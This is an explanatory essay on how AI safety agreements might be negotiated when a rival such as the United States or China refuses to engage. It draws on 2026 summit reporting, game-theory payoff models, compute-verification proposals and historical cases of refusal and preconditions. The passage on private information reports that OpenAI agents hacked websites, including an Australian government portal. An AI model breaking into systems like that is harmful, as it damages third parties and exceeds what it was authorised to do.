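# Negotiating AI safety agreements with rivals that refuse to talk

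## Why an AI safety agreement may depend on a rival who will not negotiate

In an AI safety agreement, governments or companies accept common duties to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. The most ambitious proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Few organisations can build these systems, and the two leading powers in the field, the United States and China, are rivals. An agreement may therefore achieve little unless one particular government or company joins, and that party may decline to negotiate or prefer to negotiate about something else.

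On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In separate talks with Trump later that day, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

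The full record is more mixed than those two statements, in which China was willing and the United States refused. Trump had agreed with Xi in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry reported that in Shenzhen he too called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But at the end of September he had said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because doing so would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

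A rival can refuse contact, a proposed agenda, serious bargaining or a binding commitment. Trump accepted contact and a narrow agenda but rejected global rules. Which side refuses also depends on the agreement proposed. Xi's call for coordination, as Xinhua reported it, included no offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and Beijing might be more reluctant than Washington to accept a treaty that required them.

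### What the parties might agree to, and how firmly

The least demanding kind of agreement is a promise to warn the other side. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from September 2026 in which the White House and China's State Council each announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. If an AI system in one country broke into a computer network in the other, officials could use such a channel to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated.

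Testing standards would be more demanding, because they would set out what developers must check before they release a model, and perhaps what result counts as a pass. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would share testing methods in the new dialogue. That falls short of a common standard, because each side could hear the other's methods and go on testing as before.

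The most demanding agreements limit development, for example by capping the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to the risk. They suspect that a better rule would let a dangerous project go ahead only after an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. They set that rule aside for most of their analysis because the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to know what a good safety case would contain.

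The parties may be states or companies, and the difference matters more in some countries than in others. Private firms lead advanced AI development in the United States, while China's approach is more centralised and state-directed, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). A US president who promised to limit training runs would still need a way, normally legislation, to make American firms comply. A company can make promises only about its own conduct, not that of its government or competitors.

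Agreements also differ in how firmly they bind:

| Form | Who makes it | What holds the parties to it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | States | International law. Breach is a legal wrong, though other states must usually respond to it themselves |
| Political declaration | States | Reputation and the prospect of further dealings; no legal duty |
| Company pledge | Companies | Public, customer and staff pressure; the company can usually revise it alone |

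A treaty is slow to make because the parties have to agree on a text and, in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must ordinarily consent. A political declaration avoids much of this work. In the September announcements, for example, the White House wrote that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would next meet by November, while the State Council wrote that an "AI Dialogue" would next meet in November, and the two sides did not have to agree on a name. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The understanding from Shenzhen that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI is even less formal than a declaration. Bessent described it in a television interview, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control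 of military SI*.

Company pledges can be just as loose, though a firm may make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if named competitors make or keep a matching one. How formal a commitment is doesn't determine how much it requires. Two states could sign a formal treaty to set up a telephone line, and a company could promise in a blog post to stop training new models.

### When one absent rival undoes the restraint of the rest

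Suppose four of the five leading AI developers agree to stop at some level of capability and the fifth carries on. The fifth is a holdout, a party whose participation matters but who stays outside the agreement. It may create the danger the four hoped to avert. It also draws customers and perhaps researchers away from them, and their governments begin to worry about falling behind. These pressures make restraint harder to sustain, so some of the four may leave the agreement.

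An agreement can still do some good without the holdout. With four fewer developers at the frontier, there are fewer chances of an accident there, and if the holdout is well behind, the others gain some time. But the more the danger comes from the most capable system, wherever it is, the less partial membership achieves.

Incident warnings depend less on a rival's cooperation. If three governments agree to alert one another, each gains something even if a fourth stays out, and the fourth gets no lead by doing so. A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs both governments to take part, but either loses almost nothing by offering one and getting no reply. Testing standards fall in between, because a developer learns something useful from testing its own model whatever its rivals do, but a rival that skips the tests can release sooner.

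This helps explain why proposals for US–China cooperation so often begin with warnings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two governments can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in attending. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss unsafe encounters. Its working group met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). An expert quoted in China Daily makes a similar case from the Chinese side, pointing out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risk while competing fiercely. He proposes cooperation in areas such as crisis communication, AI-enabled cybercrime and the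 safety testing of models, but does not list limits on development.

One objection to this premise is that a government far enough ahead may not need its rival's agreement. Scher and Thiergart concede this. If strict export controls on advanced AI chips (legal limits on selling them abroad) and very strong security around the models preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. Bessent came close to this view on 20 November, when he said that China was probably many years behind in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

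He was defending his own government's policy, though, and in the same interview he described "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A country can be behind in chips and still build AI that worries its rival. Export controls also cause disputes. Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. If a government relies on controls instead of an agreement and its lead later shrinks, it may find an agreement harder to get.

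### Two games

Two simple models from game theory show different reasons why rivals might fail to hold back together. In both, each side chooses between restraint and racing, which means developing frontier AI as fast as it can. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and show how much one side values each outcome, with higher being better. The other side faces the same numbers.

| This side | The rival | Payoff to this side in the assurance game | Payoff to this side in the prisoner's dilemma |
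|---|---|---:|---:|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, neither side wants to exploit the other. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 4 and racing only 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and unilateral restraint (limiting one's own conduct without waiting for the rival) yields 0. Each side therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint can last once it exists, but so can mutual racing, because each side doubts that the other will hold back and would drop from 2 to 0 if it stopped alone.

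The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military or commercial advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get from mutual restraint.

In the assurance game, convincing evidence that the rival will hold back solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence encourages racing, because a side gains by racing when its rival holds back. Cooperation then requires something that makes cheating less attractive, such as a penalty, a good chance of early detection, or a long relationship in which cheating now means losing cooperation later.

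The game that best describes AI depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much winning is worth. If an uncontrolled system would harm the country that built it as badly as any other, there is less to gain from racing alone, and the situation moves towards the assurance game. The same two parties can also face different games in different agreements. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, which is roughly how one would talk about an assurance game, but he did not talk about chips that way.

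A government's decision to race on AI depends as much on what it believes about its rival as on the payoffs. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. A government that would willingly match its rival's restraint will still race if it thinks the rival is certain to race.

In both models, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a particular government may not. One that expects to win, or thinks the danger is slight, could knowingly prefer the race, leaving negotiators no limit that both sides would want. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, where he called AI "almost completely good", fit this possibility at least as well as they fit either model. But he was speaking publicly and was about to meet his main competitor, so the remarks are weak evidence of what he would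 accept.

### Private information, commitment and verification

Private information is what one party knows about itself that the other cannot observe, and that it may have reason to misstate. A government might know, for example, how capable its best unreleased model is, while its rival has to guess. Intentions are hard to observe too. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. This is plausible. Daily Sabah reports that agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into websites that included an Australian government portal. The victim of such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether anyone ordered it. An incident channel lets the other government explain, but the victim still has to decide whether to believe it.

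Even when neither side is hiding anything, a commitment problem can remain: a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Two governments might both want a one-year halt to large training runs, yet refuse to begin because either could restart in the tenth month and build a lead that the other could never close. Sincerity at the signing does not help much, because the temptation to restart comes later, possibly when a different government is in power.

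Verification is the usual remedy for part of this. Scher and Thiergart define it as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They also have to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond. Discovering secret training after a year would not help if a few months of it were enough to decide the race.

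Counting chips is the simplest of the three tasks they examine. The second is to show that chips at a known site are not being used for a forbidden training run. A data centre could keep a register of its computing jobs, and a verifier could re-run a sample of them in a facility both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unaccounted chip-hours were too few for a violation. These checks are weakest against distributed training, in which developers spread one run across many sites. A state that wanted to cheat could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones. The third is to confirm that the model outsiders test is the one its developer actually uses.

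They concluded in November 2024 that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even at short notice, although most of the methods still needed years of research. Physical access can often replace the missing technology. But they assume substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection, and a rival that refuses to negotiate offers neither. Even governments that are willing to negotiate may leave verification unsettled. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

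## Why a party refuses to negotiate

Verification is of little use until a rival agrees to talk, and many rivals refuse. Mastro and Siegel (2023), in *Talking to the Enemy*, report that in more than half of the wars since the Second World War, at least one side refused to talk, publicly or privately, throughout the fighting. Scholars have studied refusal closely in wartime, and several of the reasons they give also apply to AI, though rivals at peace have less to fear from talking than rivals at war.

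### Four ways of refusing

Some parties refuse any contact. In May and June 1940, as France fell, Winston Churchill would not negotiate with Hitler. Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues (2019) attribute this partly to a fear of appearing weak, in a *book review roundtable* on the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro's *The Costs of Conversation*. More generous terms can't overcome this kind of refusal, because the other party won't hear them. A way to make contact with less risk of appearing weak might help, such as an intermediary whose messages both sides can later deny.

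In other cases the parties meet but cannot agree on what to discuss. The Korean armistice talks opened on 10 July 1951, but the two sides did not agree on an agenda until 26 July. China and North Korea wanted it to include the withdrawal of foreign troops, which the American-led United Nations Command refused to discuss. They settled on a vaguer item about recommendations to the governments concerned. Parties in a dispute over the agenda can likewise rename the awkward topic, split it, or leave it to another forum.

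A delegation may also attend talks without bargaining. From the spring of 1968 North Vietnam was willing to talk directly to the United States but, as Mastro and Siegel note, still made offers it did not intend the United States to accept. The peace agreement came only in January 1973. Holding more meetings does little to change this behavior. The other side has to make waiting less attractive, for instance with an offer that expires, and should avoid making a concession to secure each new round.

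The last kind of refusal is easy to miss because the party negotiates in earnest but then refuses to be bound by the agreement. American diplomats helped write the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any climate treaty that set no emissions limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The remedy is to find out early whose consent is missing and what would win it, or to choose a form of commitment that the negotiators can deliver without it.

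In Shenzhen, Trump refused to be bound by global rules. But he and Xi already talk, so an intermediary would add little. If a government refused to meet at all, an intermediary might be the only thing worth trying.

### Reasons to stay away

A party has no reason to negotiate if it prefers the status quo to any deal it could get. James Fearon's 1995 model of war, which Mastro and Siegel extend, suggests that this should be rare among enemies who are already fighting. In the model, states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy value worth *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If *p* is 0.6 and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are both 0.1, A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.3, so fighting wastes 0.2. Both sides would do better with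 any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting.

Whenever fighting is costly and the parties can divide the stake, some split exists that both prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore explained war mainly by private information and commitment problems.

Unlike a war, an AI race may benefit a government that takes part, so there may be no losses for a settlement to prevent. A government that sees the race this way will refuse any limit on development until it changes its view of the danger or the potential gains.

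Other parties want a deal but would rather wait until they are stronger. In October 1962 Chinese troops broke through India's border defences, then halted to give talks a chance. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, refused to negotiate until they withdrew. One contributor to the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues thinks Nehru was probably delaying until outside help, above all from the United States and Britain, made India stronger. Nehru misjudged the war, and on 19 November he wrote to President Kennedy to ask for extensive assistance. The next day China declared a unilateral ceasefire, and it later withdrew.

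Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* models a similar delay in civil wars. The government first makes offers that no rebel group would accept, then makes an acceptable one if the rebels survive long enough. The government benefits from waiting because some rebel groups may collapse in the meantime. A government that expects its rival's AI industry to run short of chips has the same reason to put off serious bargaining. However, both sides can believe that delay will improve their bargaining position, and at least one will be wrong.

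Talking can also confer status. Ari (2022) describes governments that refuse to negotiate with armed groups to avoid granting them recognition, and instead call them bandits or terrorists. Recognition matters less between Washington and Beijing, which have had full diplomatic relations since 1979.

A commitment problem can prevent talks from starting, since a party gains little by negotiating a promise it expects the other side to break. The distrust may also be within one side. *Bargaining with Insurgencies in the Shadow of Infighting* (Best and Bapat, 2018) argues that rebel leaders sometimes reject a government's offer because they cannot convincingly promise to share the benefits with rivals in their own movement, and fear a fight with those rivals. A government concession would not remove that fear, and might make it worse by giving the rebels more to fight over.

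### The cost of appearing weak

Mastro's own explanation is that a government refuses to talk when it believes both that the enemy would take an offer of talks as a sign of weakness and that the enemy could exploit that weakness by escalating.

The fear of appearing weak can keep a party from talks even when a deal would benefit it. Suppose a party expects to gain 10 if talks succeed and to lose 4 by appearing weak, whether or not they succeed. It should talk only if the chance of a deal is above 40%, because only then is the expected gain more than 4. It would therefore refuse at a 30% chance, where the expected gain is 3, and talk at 50%, where it is 5. A secret channel that halved the loss would lower the break-even point to 20%.

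The gain in that example is fixed, but in Mastro and Siegel's simpler model it depends on what the other side infers. State B decides whether to open talks with state A. Opening talks harms B by making it look weak, and A then makes one offer that B can accept or reject. A does not know how much the war is hurting B. Suppose only states suffering more than some threshold would open talks. A can infer this, so it offers just enough to satisfy a state exactly at the threshold. That state ends up no better off than if it had kept fighting, and it has also been harmed by looking weak, so it would have done better to stay silent. A state suffering slightly more is now at the threshold and faces the same problem. The reasoning repeats until no state opens talks, however small the harm from looking weak, unless some would accept getting nothing.

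This result depends a good deal on the rule that A makes a single final offer, which lets A keep nearly everything the two sides save by not fighting. If B could expect a fair share, a small loss would probably not deter it from talking. Mastro and Siegel also offer a less drastic second model, in which the loss arises because A may escalate. In that model, states open talks when their opponent would lose too much by escalating, or when they have already done something that shows they can withstand escalation and that weaker states would not want to copy.

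Their main illustration is the Vietnam War. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States backed more than two thousand attempts to open talks without preconditions, according to Reiter and colleagues, while sending hundreds of thousands of troops and stepping up its bombing. North Vietnam rejected them all. In January 1968 its forces and their allies attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, which failed militarily but shocked the American public. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam and announced that he would not seek re-election. Hanoi agreed to talk three days later. According to Mastro, North Vietnam had by then proved its resilience, and Johnson's troubles at home made further escalation unlikely.

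The timing fits her theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation: Hanoi had always demanded an end to the bombing, and Johnson had just granted much of it.

Leaders clearly believe that offering to talk conveys weakness, but this may be a myth. Nobody has yet shown, from archives or laboratory experiments, that opponents see such offers as weakness. Reiter and colleagues, who raise this doubt, also point out that in the First World War both sides were open to talks and fought on because neither would concede enough. When parties refuse to meet and also make incompatible demands, it is hard to tell which prolongs the conflict.

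In the AI race, the equivalent of escalation would be spending more on training runs or tightening export controls. If a government proposed a pause, its rival might think that the proposing government's laboratories were falling behind. A government can ask for a hotline without giving that impression, which is another reason warnings are easier to discuss than limits.

Talks can also be useful without an agreement. A delegation can gain time, learn about the other side's plans, make propaganda, or impress third countries. The strategist Fred Iklé called these uses side effects in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). In the earlier example, a party would gain 10 from a deal and lose 4 by looking weak. If the chance of a deal is only 10%, its expected gain is 1, less than the 4 it would lose, so it should stay away. If the meetings also yield intelligence worth 4, the total gain is 5 and it should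 attend. Attendance alone is therefore poor evidence that a party wants to settle.

### Evidence from civil wars

Kaplow, in *The Negotiation Calculus*, tests whether negotiating can itself harm the parties in conflicts within states. He expects parties to avoid talks when they fear alienating their supporters at home or abroad, when talking might legitimize their opponent or show weakness to other groups with demands, and when they can't find a reliable partner. His statistical tests support this. He concludes that in some conflicts the parties would reach an agreement if they could overcome these obstacles to talking.

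Kalin and Abduljaber (2020) take up Kaplow's idea with further measures. Their unit is the dyad-year, one government and one rebel group in conflict during one year. They have 991 of these from 1989 to 2008, and the two sides talked in 280 of them, or 28%. Using logistic regression, they estimate how each feature of a conflict changes the odds of talks when the others stay the same. An odds ratio above 1 means that talks are more likely, and below 1 less likely. These are some of the results from their fullest model:

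| Feature of the conflict | Effect they expected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Each further rebel group fighting the government | Fewer talks | 0.86 |
| Rebels have a link to a legal political party | More talks | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Rebels get military support from a non-state group | Fewer talks | 0.41 |
| Rebels get military support from a foreign state | Fewer talks | 1.80 |
| Rebels control territory | More talks | 3.51 |
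| Rebels match the government's military strength | More talks | 1.12 (not significant) |

The first row supports the idea that governments worry about encouraging other groups. An odds ratio of 0.86 would lower a 28% chance of talks to about 25%, which is a modest effect for one extra group, but some governments face several. The evidence that governments refuse talks to avoid legitimising rebels is weaker. If that were their reason, they should be more willing to meet groups that already have a legal political wing, and the data show no sign of this. Contrary to expectation, rebels backed by a foreign state enter talks more often.

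Kalin and Abduljaber count any discussion of the conflict as negotiation, even one about exchanging prisoners, so their figures show when enemies make contact but are little guide to when they bargain seriously. The study also treats each year of the same conflict as a separate case, and its correlations cannot establish what caused the talks. Its figures are for governments and rebels, so they do not carry over to AI, where the rivals are two nuclear-armed states that trade with each other.

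### Waiting for the moment to be ripe

A party that refuses now may agree later. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) explains the timing by what the parties believe, even if they are mistaken about their military position. A dispute is ripe for negotiation when each side believes it is stuck in a painful stalemate and both can see a possible way out. The pain pushes them into talks, and the way out draws them towards a settlement. Their attention is most focused when a disaster is near or they have just escaped one.

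The common objection is that observers recognise ripeness only afterwards. They conclude that the moment was ripe if talks begin, and that the stalemate did not yet hurt enough if they don't. Because this explanation fits every outcome, a diplomat cannot use it to choose a date. To avoid this problem, someone has to measure the stalemate separately from the talks it should produce.

Two studies test Zartman's argument, with mixed results. In Kalin and Abduljaber's data, talks took place in 51% of the dyad-years in which the two sides were equally strong and in 27% of the rest. Most of this difference, which would support Zartman, disappears once they control for other features of the conflict, as the last row of the table shows. Equal strength is also a crude measure of a stalemate that hurts, because two equally strong sides can be deadlocked without suffering much.

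*Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* comes closer to Zartman's condition. Using monthly battle records for 63 pairs of opponents in Africa between 1997 and 2010, it finds that rebels propose talks sooner after a run of drawn battles. A draw shows that the rebels can resist the army without suggesting that they are about to win. Still, Zartman's condition requires both sides to feel the pain, and one side can propose talks on its own.

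It isn't clear what a painful stalemate would be in frontier AI. Developers keep improving their systems, so none of them is stuck. A serious accident could cause the pain, and governments might then negotiate quickly. Relying on this is risky because the world might not recover from the first accident bad enough to change minds.

### A model of when pausing pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a state might, out of self-interest, stop racing to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

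There are two players, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system. A pausing state that wins runs no such risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − *W* for losing to a rival that wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
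- −*C* for a catastrophe, which falls on both states whoever caused it.

When both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), where Δ is the gap in capability between them and σ is uncertainty about the technology. The larger σ is, the less a given lead improves the leader's chances. A state improves its chances by racing while its rival pauses. If the two are equally capable and σ is 0.1, doing so raises its chances from 50% to 82%.

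That is enough to work out when an evenly matched state would pause. Let the winner take everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. So a state will hold back alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The same formulas give these minimum values of *C* for other positions:

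| Position (chance of winning if both make the same choice) | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong leader (90%) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Evenly matched (50%) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Distant laggard (10%) | 3.7 | 16.8 |

When two states are evenly matched, both race if *C* is below 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does, as in the assurance game, so talks could determine whether both race or both pause. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause even without an agreement.

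A wide gap changes which party refuses to pause. If *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races even if it fully understands the danger, because cutting corners on safety is its best chance of overtaking. If *C* is above 3.7, both pause.

This result depends on several assumptions, most of all on what a pause means. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, yet in their payoffs someone still wins after both states pause. A leader that pauses keeps its lead and its 90% chance of victory, so it gives up almost nothing. Suppose instead that a pause stops all development, that a state racing alone is sure to finish, and that each side values a mutual halt at 0.5, midway between winning and losing. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* to either state, and each needs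 a *C* of at least 2.3 before it will join the halt. The leader, which would previously have matched the laggard's pause even with no fear of catastrophe, now needs the same minimum *C* as the laggard. This version is closer to the training limits that a treaty might impose on the United States, and it makes the leading country's reluctance much less surprising.

The threshold also depends on the estimate of risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If a government puts the risk at 5%, the threshold for evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Lowering the stakes of defeat reduces the threshold. It drops to 0.8 when *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the benefits.

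Both states also put the same value on *C*, which real governments may not. If two states are evenly matched but one puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second would pause if the first did, but 5 is too low to justify pausing alone, so the first state's low estimate of the danger leads both to race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that estimates of the danger are rising, and cite scientists' warnings, new government safety institutes, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Opinion among voters and researchers may eventually change a government's position, but it does not show what value of *C* its would-be negotiators have in mind.

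Each state in the model chooses only once, so neither can join a pause and abandon it later. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation. They expect that if the states could choose repeatedly, a pause would stay rational only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Each state would know this before agreeing to pause, so the commitment problem would return.

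## Preconditions: demands made before talks begin

Some parties neither accept talks nor rule them out, but set conditions for starting them. A precondition is something, large or small, that one party must do or accept before the other will begin talks. For example, diplomats who refuse to meet until a rival stops enriching uranium have set a precondition. If they instead ask the rival to stop during the first session, they have made an opening demand, which they can later soften or trade. Asking to put enrichment on the agenda is a smaller request than either, since the rival agrees only to discuss it.

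Linkage makes progress in one dispute depend on progress in another, as in the idea that the United States and China could trade "chips for safety." Negotiators can link two disputes as part of a bargain during talks, but linkage becomes a precondition when a party won't discuss one subject until it gets its way on the other.

### What preconditions ask for

The most common precondition is a change of conduct, usually an end to violence. Malhotra's *Without Conditions* (2009), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of Northern Ireland, where peacemakers excluded Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), from talks until the IRA stopped its attacks.

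Some preconditions are demands for recognition. In April 2009 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to want the Palestinian Authority to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before talks on a final settlement, though his office backtracked after criticism. Other preconditions are demands for a substantive concession, meaning part of what the talks are supposed to settle. Netanyahu's demand was arguably both, because most Palestinians believed that it would undermine their claim that refugees from the wars of 1948 and 1967 could return.

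A precondition may also restrict who attends. Governments often refuse to negotiate with anyone linked to terrorism. Malhotra thinks this is usually a mistake, because people with no such links can't stop the violence. Northern Ireland's Unionists would not negotiate with the IRA, but they could bargain about its violence because Sinn Féin took part in the talks.

### The case for a costly demand

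A rival may agree to talks only to stall. A rival that wants a settlement has more to gain from talks, so it should be willing to give up more to get them. If a precondition requires giving up more than talks are worth to a stalling rival, but less than they are worth to a sincere one, only the sincere one will meet it. Meeting the demand is then better evidence of sincerity than a promise.

Suppose that a sincere party values talks at 10 and a stalling party values them at 3:

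| Cost of meeting the demand | Sincere party | Stalling party | What the demander learns |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gains 8, so complies | Gains 1, so complies | Nothing |
| 5 | Gains 5, so complies | Loses 2, so refuses | Which kind of rival it faces |
| 12 | Loses 2, so refuses | Loses 9, so refuses | Nothing |

Suppose talks are worth 10 to a sincere party and 3 to a stalling one. Only the sincere party will accept a precondition whose burden is between 3 and 10, but the side making the demand has to guess where that range lies, and there may be no such range. If the time or intelligence a stalling party gains from talks is worth 11 to it, it will accept any precondition the sincere party would.

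The test depends on how much the rival gives up by complying, and the demander need not gain anything. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* distinguishes a concession's value as a signal from its material value, and shows that when a concession has both, the parties may deliberately destroy some of the material value. A government that wanted only information could therefore demand a large but useless sacrifice, such as an extravagant gift. Governments nearly always ask for something they want anyway, which makes it hard to know whether they are testing their rival or just want the concession.

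### What can go wrong

If a precondition requires a rival to concede the very thing it wanted to negotiate, even a sincere rival has little reason to attend the talks.

A party can't trade a concession it has already made, even a smaller one. Suppose that 6 of the 10 in the example came from what the sincere party hoped to get in return for this concession. If it conceded first, the talks would be worth only 4 to it, so it would refuse a demand to give up something worth 5, and the demander would mistake it for a staller.

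Meeting a precondition also shows how badly a party wants to talk. In Fearon's model of civil war, a government would like to identify weak rebels by making a tough offer that only they would accept. But it would then exploit their weakness by changing the deal, so the offer doesn't separate weak rebels from strong ones. Preconditions create a similar problem. Suppose a party values the talks at 10 and gives up something worth 5 to get them. It still values the talks at 10, so the other side could then demand something worth another 6. A party that foresees this will refuse the first demand, because it would give up 11 in total for talks worth 10.

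The example also assumes that the rival can comply. When Ariel Sharon, as Israel's prime minister, refused to negotiate until Palestinian violence stopped, the Palestinian Authority could not meet the demand because it did not control Hamas, the militant group behind much of the violence. Malhotra points out that such a demand lets extremists veto talks.

Finally, a party may make a demand because it knows the rival will reject it. This lets the party avoid talks without openly refusing them, and blame the rival for their absence.

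### Telling a test from a refusal

Malhotra considers a precondition reasonable only if the other side can meet it and would keep most of its bargaining power after doing so. The Sri Lankan government's demand for a temporary ceasefire passed both tests, because the Tamil Tigers controlled all the anti-government violence and could resume it if talks failed. The war still ended in a military victory for the government, so a reasonable precondition doesn't guarantee a settlement. Malhotra draws on a handful of cases like this one rather than a systematic comparison.

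His criteria help an observer judge the demand, but the motive behind it can still be unclear. Preconditions appeal to politicians who oppose talks, because an unmet one gives them an excuse, and to those who favour talks, because a rival's compliance is an early success to show a doubtful public. An observer can learn more from how the demanding government behaves. If it is using the demand as a test, it should be able to explain exactly what would satisfy it and should consider a different but similarly difficult step. If the rival complies, it should begin talks without adding a new demand.

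Suppose a government insisted that its rival stop training new AI models before any talks about limiting them. The rival could restart its training runs later, but it could not recover the months it had lost to competitors. It would also have to prove that it had stopped, and the two sides would first have to negotiate the inspections needed for that.

### Iran's enrichment programme, 2006–2013

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The same centrifuges can produce the few per cent that most power stations need or the far higher share needed for a weapon. Iran had suspended its enrichment work while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it. The three governments wanted Iran to suspend it again before they would return to talks.

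The United States had so far stayed out of Europe's talks with Iran. On 31 May 2006, Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, announced that it would join as soon as Iran "fully and verifiably" suspended enrichment and reprocessing, which can extract plutonium from spent fuel (Rice, 2006, *Press Conference on Iran*). She presented this as a test, saying it was "time to know whether Iran is serious about negotiation or not". But when a reporter asked what was unclear about Iran's intentions, she replied that most of the evidence so far was discouraging.

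She also had other governments in mind. When asked whether Russia and China would support sanctions if Iran refused, she called the offer "the last excuse in some sense", because some people had argued that Iran might respond if the Americans took part. So a refusal would be useful to Washington even if it revealed nothing new about Iran.

Iran's government dismissed the offer as "propaganda", although its foreign minister said that Tehran was willing to talk, according to Democracy Now!'s *US Offers Negotiations If Iran Suspends Nuclear Enrichment*. In October it formally refused. This surprised Nicholas Burns, the State Department official in charge of the issue, who said in *Remarks at the National Conference of Editorial Writers* (2007), "We thought the bar was low enough." He said that it made no sense to negotiate while Iran continued its nuclear research, and that in return for a suspension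 the six powers (the United States, the three Europeans, Russia and China) would have suspended sanctions during the talks. But the UN Security Council did not impose its first sanctions on the programme until that December, so in June this was largely a promise not to impose them.

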